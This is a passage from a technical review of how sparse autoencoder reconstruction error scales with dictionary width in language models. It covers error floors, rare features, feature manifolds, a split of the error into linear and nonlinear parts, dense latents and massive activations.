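The best evidence for a floor comes from Gemma 2. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared a power law plus a constant with three other formulas, one of which replaced the constant with a second, slower power law. The comparison covered six layers and dictionaries of up to about a million latents. The formula with the constant scored best at five of the six layers on a standard measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. This supports a floor as a description of the widths tested, but not as a limit for all widths.

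An extrapolated floor therefore justifies the conclusion that, for this layer, training method and number of active latents, no feasible increase in width would remove most of the remaining error. It doesn't prove that what the dictionary misses is noise, or that another kind of dictionary would miss it too.

The floor is also an average over tokens. Engels and colleagues, who fitted a power law with a constant to SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, also forecast the error on each token. They multiplied a narrow SAE's squared error on each token by the same number for every token, then compared the result with a wider SAE's error. The forecasts were accurate overall, though less so when the widths were far apart. Wide dictionaries thus mostly fail on the same tokens as narrow ones. Before training a wide dictionary, an investigator can run a narrow one over the relevant transcripts to see which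 tokens would probably remain badly reconstructed.

### Larger models and the cost of width

A forecast from a small model is too optimistic for a larger one. Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design, always with 32 active latents. The larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and they also had a worse width exponent. The paper doesn't give the exponents as numbers, but even a drop from 0.20 to 0.15 would raise the growth in width needed to halve the part of the error that shrinks with width from 32-fold to 102-fold.

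Training compute rises faster than dictionary width. The encoder has to score every latent on every token, so the compute per token is roughly proportional to the width $n$. Wider dictionaries also need more tokens before the error stops improving, and for GPT-4 the number of tokens grew as about $n^{0.65}$. Total compute therefore grows as about $n^{1.65}$. Doubling the width takes about 3 times as much compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 45 times as much. Halving the shrinking part of the error at 32 active latents, which requires a dictionary 71 times as wide, would take about 1,100 times as much.

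Even this estimate is probably too low for very wide dictionaries. If the number of training tokens kept growing more slowly than the width, each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from, so Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break at some point. They had to split their 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts to train it, and it had not reached its best error after 40 billion tokens.

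The dictionary can also have more parameters than the model it explains. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so an SAE with 1,048,576 latents has about 7.5 billion parameters in its encoder and decoder, nearly as many as the model's 9 billion. An SAE with 16.8 million latents would have 120 billion, and it would cover only one layer.

Because of these costs, developers often stop training wide dictionaries early. Zaher and colleagues note that the widest SAEs in Gemma Scope are the furthest from convergence. Investigators who download a wide dictionary should therefore expect a higher error than a formula for fully trained dictionaries predicts.

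### Concepts that occur rarely

An average error doesn't show whether a particular concept will get its own latent. Templeton and colleagues examined this in Claude 3 Sonnet for groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. As Engels and colleagues describe the result, a concept's frequency predicted whether the dictionary learned it.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a simple model in which each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, so one latent can reconstruct it perfectly. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. If the feature occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, its latent lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common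 features. In this model, the $k$th most common concept therefore needs a dictionary with at least $k$ latents.

Take a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens. To find its rank, we need to know how frequency falls with rank. Michaud and colleagues describe the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet's data as roughly following Zipf's law, under which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. If the most common feature occurs on one token in ten, the feature at rank $i$ occurs on a share $0.1/i$ of tokens. The concept's rank is then

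$$i = \frac{0.1}{10^{-8}} = 10 \text{ million}$$

So the dictionary needs about 10 million working latents, and ten times as many for a concept ten times rarer. If 65% of latents were dead, as in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the total width would have to be about 29 million. If only 7% were dead, the rate Gao and colleagues reached, it would be about 11 million.

This estimate depends heavily on the frequency law. If frequency fell as $i^{-1.5}$, the rank would be 46,000. If it fell as $i^{-0.74}$, the slope that Michaud and colleagues measured among the latents of one Gemma Scope SAE, the rank would be 2.9 billion. The calculation is useful for comparing concepts, but it can't reliably estimate the width needed to recover any one of them.

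Training can also fail to produce the latent even in a dictionary that is wide enough. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, and training then adjusts it to fit whatever error remains. A latent for our concept would be inactive through about 90% of such stretches, so training would keep pushing it towards something else. Gao and colleagues describe one active token in 10 million as "in some sense the minimum density" for their latents, though they add that rarer latents may be possible because this adjustment has a small weight in training. Even their 40 billion training tokens would contain the concept only about 400 times.

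Michaud and colleagues cite *The dark matter of neural networks?*, a July 2024 note by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, for the possibility that activations contain an extraordinary number of very rare features that dictionaries miss. Such features could be individually negligible and still matter together. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.1}$, slightly faster than under Zipf's law, the features beyond the ten-millionth account for about 19% of all feature occurrences. Widening a dictionary from 10 million to 10 billion latents would reduce this share only to about 9%. Over any practical range of widths, this long tail would be hard to distinguish from an error floor, even though everything missing would be ordinary features.

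The easiest response is to change the training text. If the concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens of a coding agent's transcripts, and concept frequencies there follow the same law, it moves from rank 10 million to rank 10,000. This only helps an investigator who can guess where the concept appears. A goal that influences the model in many unrelated situations may not be concentrated in any one kind of text.

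### Features that take up many latents

The frequency argument assumes that each feature needs one latent. But a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface instead of along one direction (a feature manifold) can use up many latents. Engels and colleagues report circular features in the Mistral and Llama models.

Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Four latents can cover the circle if neighbouring ones combine to reconstruct the points between them. With 24 latents, each covers a shorter arc and is active less often. The loss, which includes the sparsity penalty, kept falling slightly until the SAEs had dozens of latents. The later latents made the reconstruction sparser and more accurate but represented nothing new.

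In a full dictionary, these extra latents compete with rare features. Suppose a dictionary has $N$ latents and gives $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens. If $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is present, training should make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i n_i = N$$

This sum requires each latent to serve only one feature, and features to lie in perpendicular parts of the activation space. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both conditions. They assume that a feature's frequency falls with its rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that its loss falls with the number of latents representing it as $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$. This $\alpha$ describes how quickly features become rare and is different from the width exponent $\alpha(k)$ above.

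At the best allocation, one more latent lowers the sum by the same amount wherever it goes. The gain from one more latent on feature $i$ is about $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-\beta-1}$. Setting this gain equal for all features gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The result depends on whether $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. If it is, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features is finite. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. Features stop receiving latents at the rank where $n_i$ falls to about 1, so the number of features found, $D(N)$, grows as

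$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7. A dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features, and the most common feature alone takes about a third of all latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width.

A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Setting $\beta = 0.05$ gives about this result. The 97-millionth latent on the manifold then lowers the loss by about $0.05 \times (9.7 \times 10^7)^{-1.05}$, or $2 \times 10^{-10}$, in units of the most common feature's frequency.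 The first latent for the feature at rank 3 million lowers it by about the same amount, $(3 \times 10^6)^{-1.5}$.

An investigator can't tell from the scaling curve whether added latents are going to manifolds or to new features, because the loss falls as a power law either way. The exponent is $\beta$ in the first case and $\alpha$ in the second.

Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model, so it is uncertain whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues give three kinds of evidence.

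The number of latents an SAE can use depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. For spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. But real features also vary in strength, which moves points towards or away from the centre. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The SAEs had learned one positive and one negative latent for each axis of the feature's subspace. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

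They also looked for crowding in real SAEs, since many latents covering one low-dimensional manifold would have nearly identical directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only a small fraction of latents had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may be duplicates of the same latent.

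Michaud and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. When they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency, the slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and they inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26, and no positive $\beta$ could be smaller than that. Manifolds could still take over if frequencies fall more steeply among rarer features, or if the frequencies of latents differ from those of the underlying features, which Michaud and colleagues think possible. On balance, the evidence from Gemma Scope suggests the problem is not severe at widths up to a few hundred thousand latents, but it leaves open what happens in dictionaries a hundred times wider.

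### Why some layers are harder to reconstruct

The GPT-4 formula describes a single layer. Zaher and colleagues fitted similar formulas to all 844 residual stream SAEs that Gemma Scope provides for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. The error was highest in the middle layers. The width exponent was lowest in the middle and final layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, where it was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value. Gao and colleagues studied GPT-4 at that same depth. If larger models follow the same pattern, the GPT-4 formula is too optimistic for middle layers, such as the one Templeton and colleagues studied.

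Zaher and colleagues explain the differences between layers by the shape of the set of activations at each layer. They focus on two properties of that shape:

- **Intrinsic dimension** is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a typical activation and still be among real activations. It was about 15 to 26 at the layers where they fitted a floor.
- **Curvature** is how quickly the set bends away from a flat surface.

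In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in the width exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone explained 81%. The relationship also held when the researchers left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents, and each shape measure did better at this than formulas that used only the layer's depth.

These exponents, however, reflect both the rate of improvement and the height of the floor. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths in common, too few to fit a floor, so the researchers fitted plain power laws there, and a high floor makes a plain power law look flatter. Three layers of the 2B model had enough widths to fit a floor. With the floor included, their exponents were nearly the same, between 0.38 and 0.40. Without it, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. At these layers, higher curvature seems to have raised the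 floor without changing the rate of improvement.

To separate intrinsic dimension from curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial sets of activations in which the two varied independently. They trained TopK SAEs on each set, with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. The results below are for the sets with at least 7 dimensions.

| Share of variation explained by | Rate of improvement with width | Error at the largest width |
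|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |

The SAEs reconstructed completely flat sets almost perfectly, so intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width.

The proposed explanation is that the $k$ active latents on any one token can only reach points in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions, while a curved surface can bend out of that space. For a surface of dimension $d$, covering both its own directions and its bending can take up to $d + d(d+1)/2$ dimensions. For $d$ between 15 and 26, that upper limit is between 135 and 377, well above the 50 active latents in the main comparisons.

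In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that this part of the error would remain even with infinitely many latents. This is too strong, because a dictionary with a latent pointing at every activation on the surface would reconstruct each one exactly with a single active latent, even if the surface is curved. Curvature can explain why the error falls very slowly at practical widths, but it can't create an absolute limit. The paper's conclusion is more careful and leaves the infinite case open.

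The evidence from real activations is also limited. The floors follow the order of curvature and intrinsic dimension at all six layers where the researchers could fit them, but that is only six layers from two related models. The SAEs also had different amounts of training, so some of the apparent floor may reflect unfinished training. To keep a few extreme tokens from dominating the average, the researchers dropped the 5% of tokens with the highest relative error and the 5% with the lowest. Those tokens may matter most to an investigator interested in unusual ones.

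### Latents that cover a whole subspace

If features with several dimensions use up latents, one remedy is a dictionary in which a single latent can represent several dimensions, as Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) propose in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also prove that when a feature has two or more dimensions and only one latent is active for it at a time, the number of latents needed for a given error grows exponentially with the feature's dimension.

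A small calculation shows the growth. Suppose each point of a feature lies at a fixed distance from the centre, and the reconstruction must come within 10% of that distance using one active latent. Each latent then covers only points within about 5.7 degrees of its direction. Comparing the area that one latent covers with the area of the whole surface gives the minimum number of latents:

| Dimensions of the feature | Minimum number of latents |
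|---|---|
| 2 (a circle) | 32 |
| 3 (a sphere) | 399 |
| 4 | about 4,700 |

If two latents can be active at once, four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, one for each direction along its two axes. More generally, the exponential growth disappears once the number of latents that can be active on a feature is at least its number of dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that standard SAEs don't converge to this compact solution. They prove that, with an L1 penalty, training can move continuously from it to lower-loss solutions that use many nearly identical latents.

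Their alternative replaces each latent's single direction with a small group of directions that become active together. Only the few most active groups are kept on each token. An additional penalty lets a group use fewer dimensions than it has available, so a simple feature doesn't have to fill a large group. They prove that, when a group has at least as many dimensions as the feature, the best solution under their loss represents the feature with exactly one group. In a test with a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space, one group covered each shape, while five kinds of standard SAE spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents.

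This is a fair demonstration for hollow shapes, and the lower bounds of Dalili and Mahdavi concern points at one fixed distance from the centre. But Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs stop adding latents to a manifold when its points vary in their distance from the centre. How much the grouped design saves on a language model therefore depends on how much the model's features vary in strength. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof about training also relies on the L1 penalty, which TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries don't use.

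Dalili and Mahdavi report that on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, their dictionaries with grouped latents split features less often than standard SAEs and matched or outperformed them with about half the training tokens. That saving would matter if it held at larger scale, because training cost rises steeply with width. But both models are small compared with current commercial ones, and grouping latents would not help with features that are missing because they are rare.

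## Breaking the remaining error into parts

A scaling law treats the reconstruction error as a single number, so it doesn't separate the error due to features that still lack a latent, noise in the activation, and mistakes the dictionary itself introduces. A wider dictionary could add the missing latents, but it might do little about the other two. Engels and colleagues tried to separate these sources by measuring how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation.

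### Fitting a linear map to the error

Engels and colleagues fit a matrix $B$ and an offset $c$ by least squares, so that $Bx + c$ comes as close to the reconstruction error $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ as a linear map of the activation can. The prediction is the linear error, and whatever the map misses is the nonlinear error:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx - c}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

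They score the map by its $R^2$, the share of variance it explains on activations that played no part in the fit. They also compute how much of the activation's variance stays unexplained when the linear error is added to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx + c)$$

If a dictionary lacks a latent for some feature, the dictionary's error contains that feature, and a linear map can often recover the feature from the activation. A latent with a badly placed threshold produces an error that switches on and off, which a linear map can barely predict.

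Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of the first. The dictionary has a JumpReLU latent for the first number, with a threshold of 1.5. It has no latent for the second number, so the decoder offset always fills in the average, 0.5.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the error | the threshold cuts off the value 1 | no latent |
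| Variance of the error | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| $R^2$ of the linear map | 0.07 | 1 |
| Variance left after the map | 0.175 | 0 |

The FVU across both numbers is 33%, and adding back the linear error lowers it to 12%. The map recovers all of the missing feature but almost none of the threshold mistake.

Engels and colleagues compute $R^2$ for each number in the vector separately and average the results, but this average can differ greatly from the share of the total error's variance that the map predicts. In the example, the average is 0.53, although the map predicts 60% of the total variance. If the second number were 0 or 10, the map would predict 99% of the total variance, and if it were 0 or 0.1, only 8%, but the average would still be 0.53. For this reason, Shi and colleagues warn against reading the averaged $R^2$ as a share of the total error.

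### What the map predicts on three open models

Engels and colleagues applied the test to 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs come from Gemma Scope and the Llama SAEs from Llama Scope, a similar open collection. To study width and L0, they used layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, where Gemma Scope offers the most SAEs. For the other layers, they compared SAEs with an L0 of about 50 or 60. They fit each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. Overfitting was unlikely because each activation had at most 5,000 dimensions.

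The maps predicted the error vector with an $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, and the value fell as width or L0 rose. The figure in the paper's abstract, "about half" of the error, is a fair midpoint but doesn't show how wide the range is.

A second regression predicted only the squared length of the error on each token. Its $R^2$ was much higher, between 0.70 and 0.95, and was lowest in the first few and last few layers of the models. For Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 131,000 latents, the full activation predicted the size of the error better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation or the model's loss on the token. The token's identity did better only in the first few layers.

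At a fixed L0, the nonlinear error in the two middle layers stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, so the whole improvement from added width came out of the linear error. The same held on individual tokens in a sample of 100. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted curve as

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, M^{-0.317}$$

where $M$ is the width. At 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60, the two parts of the error were about equal in size. If the nonlinear part then stays constant, the curve implies roughly the following breakdown:

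| Width | Total FVU | Nonlinear part | Linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Fitted floor | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on an extrapolated floor. Engels and colleagues also inferred from their own curves that some linear error would remain even in a very wide dictionary.

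The nonlinear error may stay constant as SAE width grows only at middle layers. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, it fell somewhat with width. Gemma Scope has few SAEs at those layers, so the size of the decrease is uncertain.

Shrinkage does not fully explain why a linear map can predict SAE error. If an SAE's reconstructions are systematically too short, the error points along the activation, and a linear map can predict it by scaling the activation. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But if the map only corrected for this, its prediction would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found about 0.5.

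The 10% also looks less like shrinkage than it first did. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and accounts for 19% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is 10% shorter than the activation without undershooting on anything it represents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* supports this reading. For Gemma Scope's SAEs, it reports that rescaling the reconstructions by a factor close to 1 would minimise their error. Neither check rules out shrinkage that affects some latents much more than others.

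### How the two parts differ

A division by predictability would be of little use if the two parts behaved alike, so Engels and colleagues compared them in three ways.

They began by asking how well a linear probe could predict each part's squared length from the activation. The reasoning is that a sum of nearly perpendicular features has a predictable length. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. A probe with weights (2, 3) gives 4 + 9 = 13 when both are present and 4 when only the first is, which are exactly the squared lengths of the activation in the two cases. Varying strengths blur the prediction. For independent strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between probe and squared length is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.90. (The paper prints 0.73, which seems to be an arithmetical slip, since its own formula gives 0.90.)

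The squared length of the activation was almost perfectly predictable, which fits the idea that activations are sums of features. The linear error's length was more predictable than the nonlinear error's, so the nonlinear error looks less like a sparse sum of features.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part, using the errors of one SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. After about 100 million tokens, the FVU was 0.54 for the SAE trained on the linear error and 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error. They also ran automated interpretability on 1,000 latents from each SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Scores were about five percentage points higher for the linear error at every level of activity.

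These differences point in the expected direction, but they are small. Both SAEs left more than half of their target unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of its target. The comparison also uses only one starting SAE. It shows that the linear error is somewhat easier for a dictionary to reconstruct, but it doesn't establish whether the nonlinear error contains features.

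In the last comparison, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost predictive performance this recovered. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear error perhaps slightly ahead. The nonlinear error is therefore not just noise that has no effect on the model's predictions.

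### Where unlearned features might be

Features without latents certainly exist. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* recounts. To say which part of the error holds such features, Engels and colleagues wrote the reconstruction error as a sum of three terms:

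$$e(x) = \text{missing features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}$$

The dense component is whatever the model stores outside any small set of sparse directions, such as noise. The introduced error comes from the SAE using slightly wrong directions or strengths for the features it learned. Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. This would explain the measurements, because wider dictionaries learn more features, which shrinks the linear error but leaves the introduced error unchanged.

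They tested the proposal on data where they controlled each term. They used an SAE's reconstructions in place of activations, passed them through the same SAE again, and switched off some latents to create missing features. They added random noise to the input to imitate the dense component and to the output to imitate the introduced error. The linear map's estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error.

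In a second test, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 directions active at a time. The method failed this test. With no noise added, the unexplained share should have stayed flat as they removed more features, but it rose and then fell. They suspect that random directions lack some structure that real features have, and other work on artificial activations somewhat supports this view. Still, the method worked only on data that an SAE had already shaped.

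Superposition gives a specific reason for doubt. In the earlier model that stores two rare features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, a dictionary might have a latent for $f_1$ but none for $f_2$. Its error would then be $-f_2$ on almost every token. The best linear map from $h$ would explain only about half of the variance of that error, because $h$ varies just as much with $f_1$. The other half would count as nonlinear error, even though it comes from an ordinary missing feature. The linear map recovers a missing feature fully only if the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to everything else that is active.

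An SAE's error is a fixed function of the activation, so any part that a linear map can't predict is nonlinear by definition. "Nonlinear" therefore describes how the error depends on the activation, and we can infer little from it about how the model stores the missing information. The model may still store the missing feature along a straight line. Shi and colleagues add that if a linear map can predict some of the introduced error, the method will overestimate the dense component.

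The best evidence for the proposal is that the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed constant as the dictionaries grew. If that error contained many features in superposition, a dictionary with 60 times as many latents should have learned some of them and lowered it. The nonlinear error did fall at the other four layers, which suggests that it contained some learnable features there. The proposal is a reasonable working guess for the middle layers at the widths tested, but either part of the error could still contain features too rare for any of those dictionaries to learn.

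### What reduces each part

An SAE's encoder picks the active latents in one step. Searching for a better set with the same dictionary can lower the error, and researchers call this inference-time optimisation. Engels and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which starts with no active latents, adds the one whose direction best matches the remaining error, adjusts the strengths, and repeats until as many latents are active as the encoder used on that token.

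The search reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% on SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that it fixed easy mistakes such as shrinkage, which a linear map could already predict. This is slightly awkward for their proposal that the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's own mistakes. If they are right, little of that error comes from the encoder's choice of latents. It would have to come from the directions in the dictionary or the cap on active latents, which the search does not change.

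Information from earlier in the model helps more with the nonlinear error. Gemma Scope has SAEs for the activation at layer 19 and for the attention and MLP outputs that turn it into the activation at layer 20. Engels and colleagues used those SAEs' reconstructions as inputs to a linear regression, which predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and between 6 and 10% of the whole error. Someone drawing a diagram of the model's computation could use this to attribute part of an error node to latents in earlier layers. The layer 20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues call that figure somewhat misleading because the nonlinear error is partly computed from the reconstruction.

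Training a dictionary on one kind of text mainly reduces the linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes JumpReLU SAEs trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) at layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. They explained more variance than Gemma Scope's SAEs and had latents for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear and the enzyme catalase. The Gemma Scope latents active on the same text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

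The paper then repeats the linear and nonlinear analysis on Gemma 2 9B. Both the size of the medical SAEs' error and the error vector itself were harder to predict from the activation. Since the total error was also smaller, the linear error must have shrunk considerably. The change in the nonlinear error is less clear, because the paper reports a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs but also describes the nonlinear remainder as smaller, and these statements conflict under its definition of that FVU. The comparison also favours the medical SAEs, because all their training text came from the same kind of source and shared one format.

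Whether an SAE has a latent for the behaviour being investigated can depend on the text it was trained on. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found latents for a chat model's refusal behaviour in SAEs trained on chat data but not in SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text.

### Latents that are active all the time

The dense component in the proposal may contain useful information as well as noise. A model could need some information on nearly every token, such as the position in the sentence, and a dictionary that allows few active latents represents such information poorly. Suppose a model uses 20 perpendicular directions on every token, and an SAE has an L0 of 60. Representing all 20 would take a third of the SAE's active latents, leaving 40 for everything else. Unless those directions carry a lot of variance, the SAE reaches a lower training loss by leaving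 some of them in the error. Because SAEs of many sizes fail on the same tokens, Engels (2025) suggests in his master's thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, that they systematically miss certain subspaces, which he hypothesises contain inherently dense features.

SAEs do learn some latents of this kind, and researchers had suspected that these were faults of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by a trained SAE's dense latents from every activation, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The results were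 the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training also didn't reduce the number of dense latents, so the activations themselves seem to cause them.

Dense latents also tend to come in opposed pairs. Since a latent's activity can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent both ends of a line through the activation space. Sun and colleagues score each latent $i$ by its best match among the others,

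$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \text{sim}(\text{enc}_i, \text{enc}_j) \cdot \text{sim}(\text{dec}_i, \text{dec}_j)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two latents' encoder or decoder directions. Two opposed latents have a similarity near −1 in both, so the product is near 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-duplicates would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found none.

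They sorted the dense latents they could explain into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents respond to or do |
|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which change how certain the model is |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token |
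| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words |
| Principal component | the direction along which activations vary most |

Context-binding latents pose the biggest problem for anyone who relies on fixed descriptions. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair and asked a language model to judge whether the continuation matched the examples on which that latent had been active. For the 11 pairs that changed the output most often, the judge found the match unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may work as slots for whatever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues couldn't exclude some general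 meaning that is hard to put into words. If they are slots, a label written from the strongest examples would describe little beyond those examples.

Much of this remains uncertain. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, worked mostly on one small model, and suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They studied dense information that SAEs had captured and didn't examine the error, though their results make it plausible that the error contains more such information.

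Allowing more active latents has drawbacks. At 512 active latents in GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues saw many latents become dense. The latents also seemed noticeably harder to interpret at that setting, and the error depended much less on dictionary width than at lower L0. Engels and colleagues instead suggest adding a small dense channel beside the dictionary, so that the sparse latents don't have to carry dense information.

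### One dominant direction in models up to 70 billion parameters

No published work appears to have repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error on a model larger than Gemma 2 9B. The closest evidence comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which covers ten models from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 70B. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few positions of the activation on a few tokens. They can make a single direction account for most of the variance. In the middle layers, this direction's share of the variance, $w$, ranged from 70% to 99.9%.

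An SAE reconstructs such a direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors everywhere else. If the error along the dominant direction is negligible, then

$$\text{FVU outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models, standard SAEs left 12 to 33% of that variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries were narrow, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so wider dictionaries trained for longer would presumably do better.

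The effect probably matters less for the results of Engels and colleagues, who discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the first position alone cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. Dropping it isn't always enough, since the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7% without the first position.

Delisle and Tan then built something close to the dense channel that Engels and colleagues had suggested. They removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error outside the direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The remaining error must be spread over more directions, and a dense channel with several dimensions might recover some of it.

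Removing the dominant direction did make the dictionaries more consistent. With the direction present, an SAE used between 38 and 106 latents to reconstruct it, each pointing partly along it, and a second training run used a different set. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no close match in the other run. Removing the direction raised the share of the top 50 that recurred in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An investigator who ranks latents by importance without checking for a dominant direction may therefore be studying latents that would not recur in another training run.

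## Detecting features that split or fall silent as dictionaries grow

Widening a dictionary adds latents for new concepts, but it also changes how the dictionary represents concepts that a narrower one already covered, in ways that error figures don't show. A general latent may split into several specific ones. It may also remain, but with exceptions that its description doesn't mention, so the concept can be present on a token even when the latent doesn't fire.

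### From one latent to eleven

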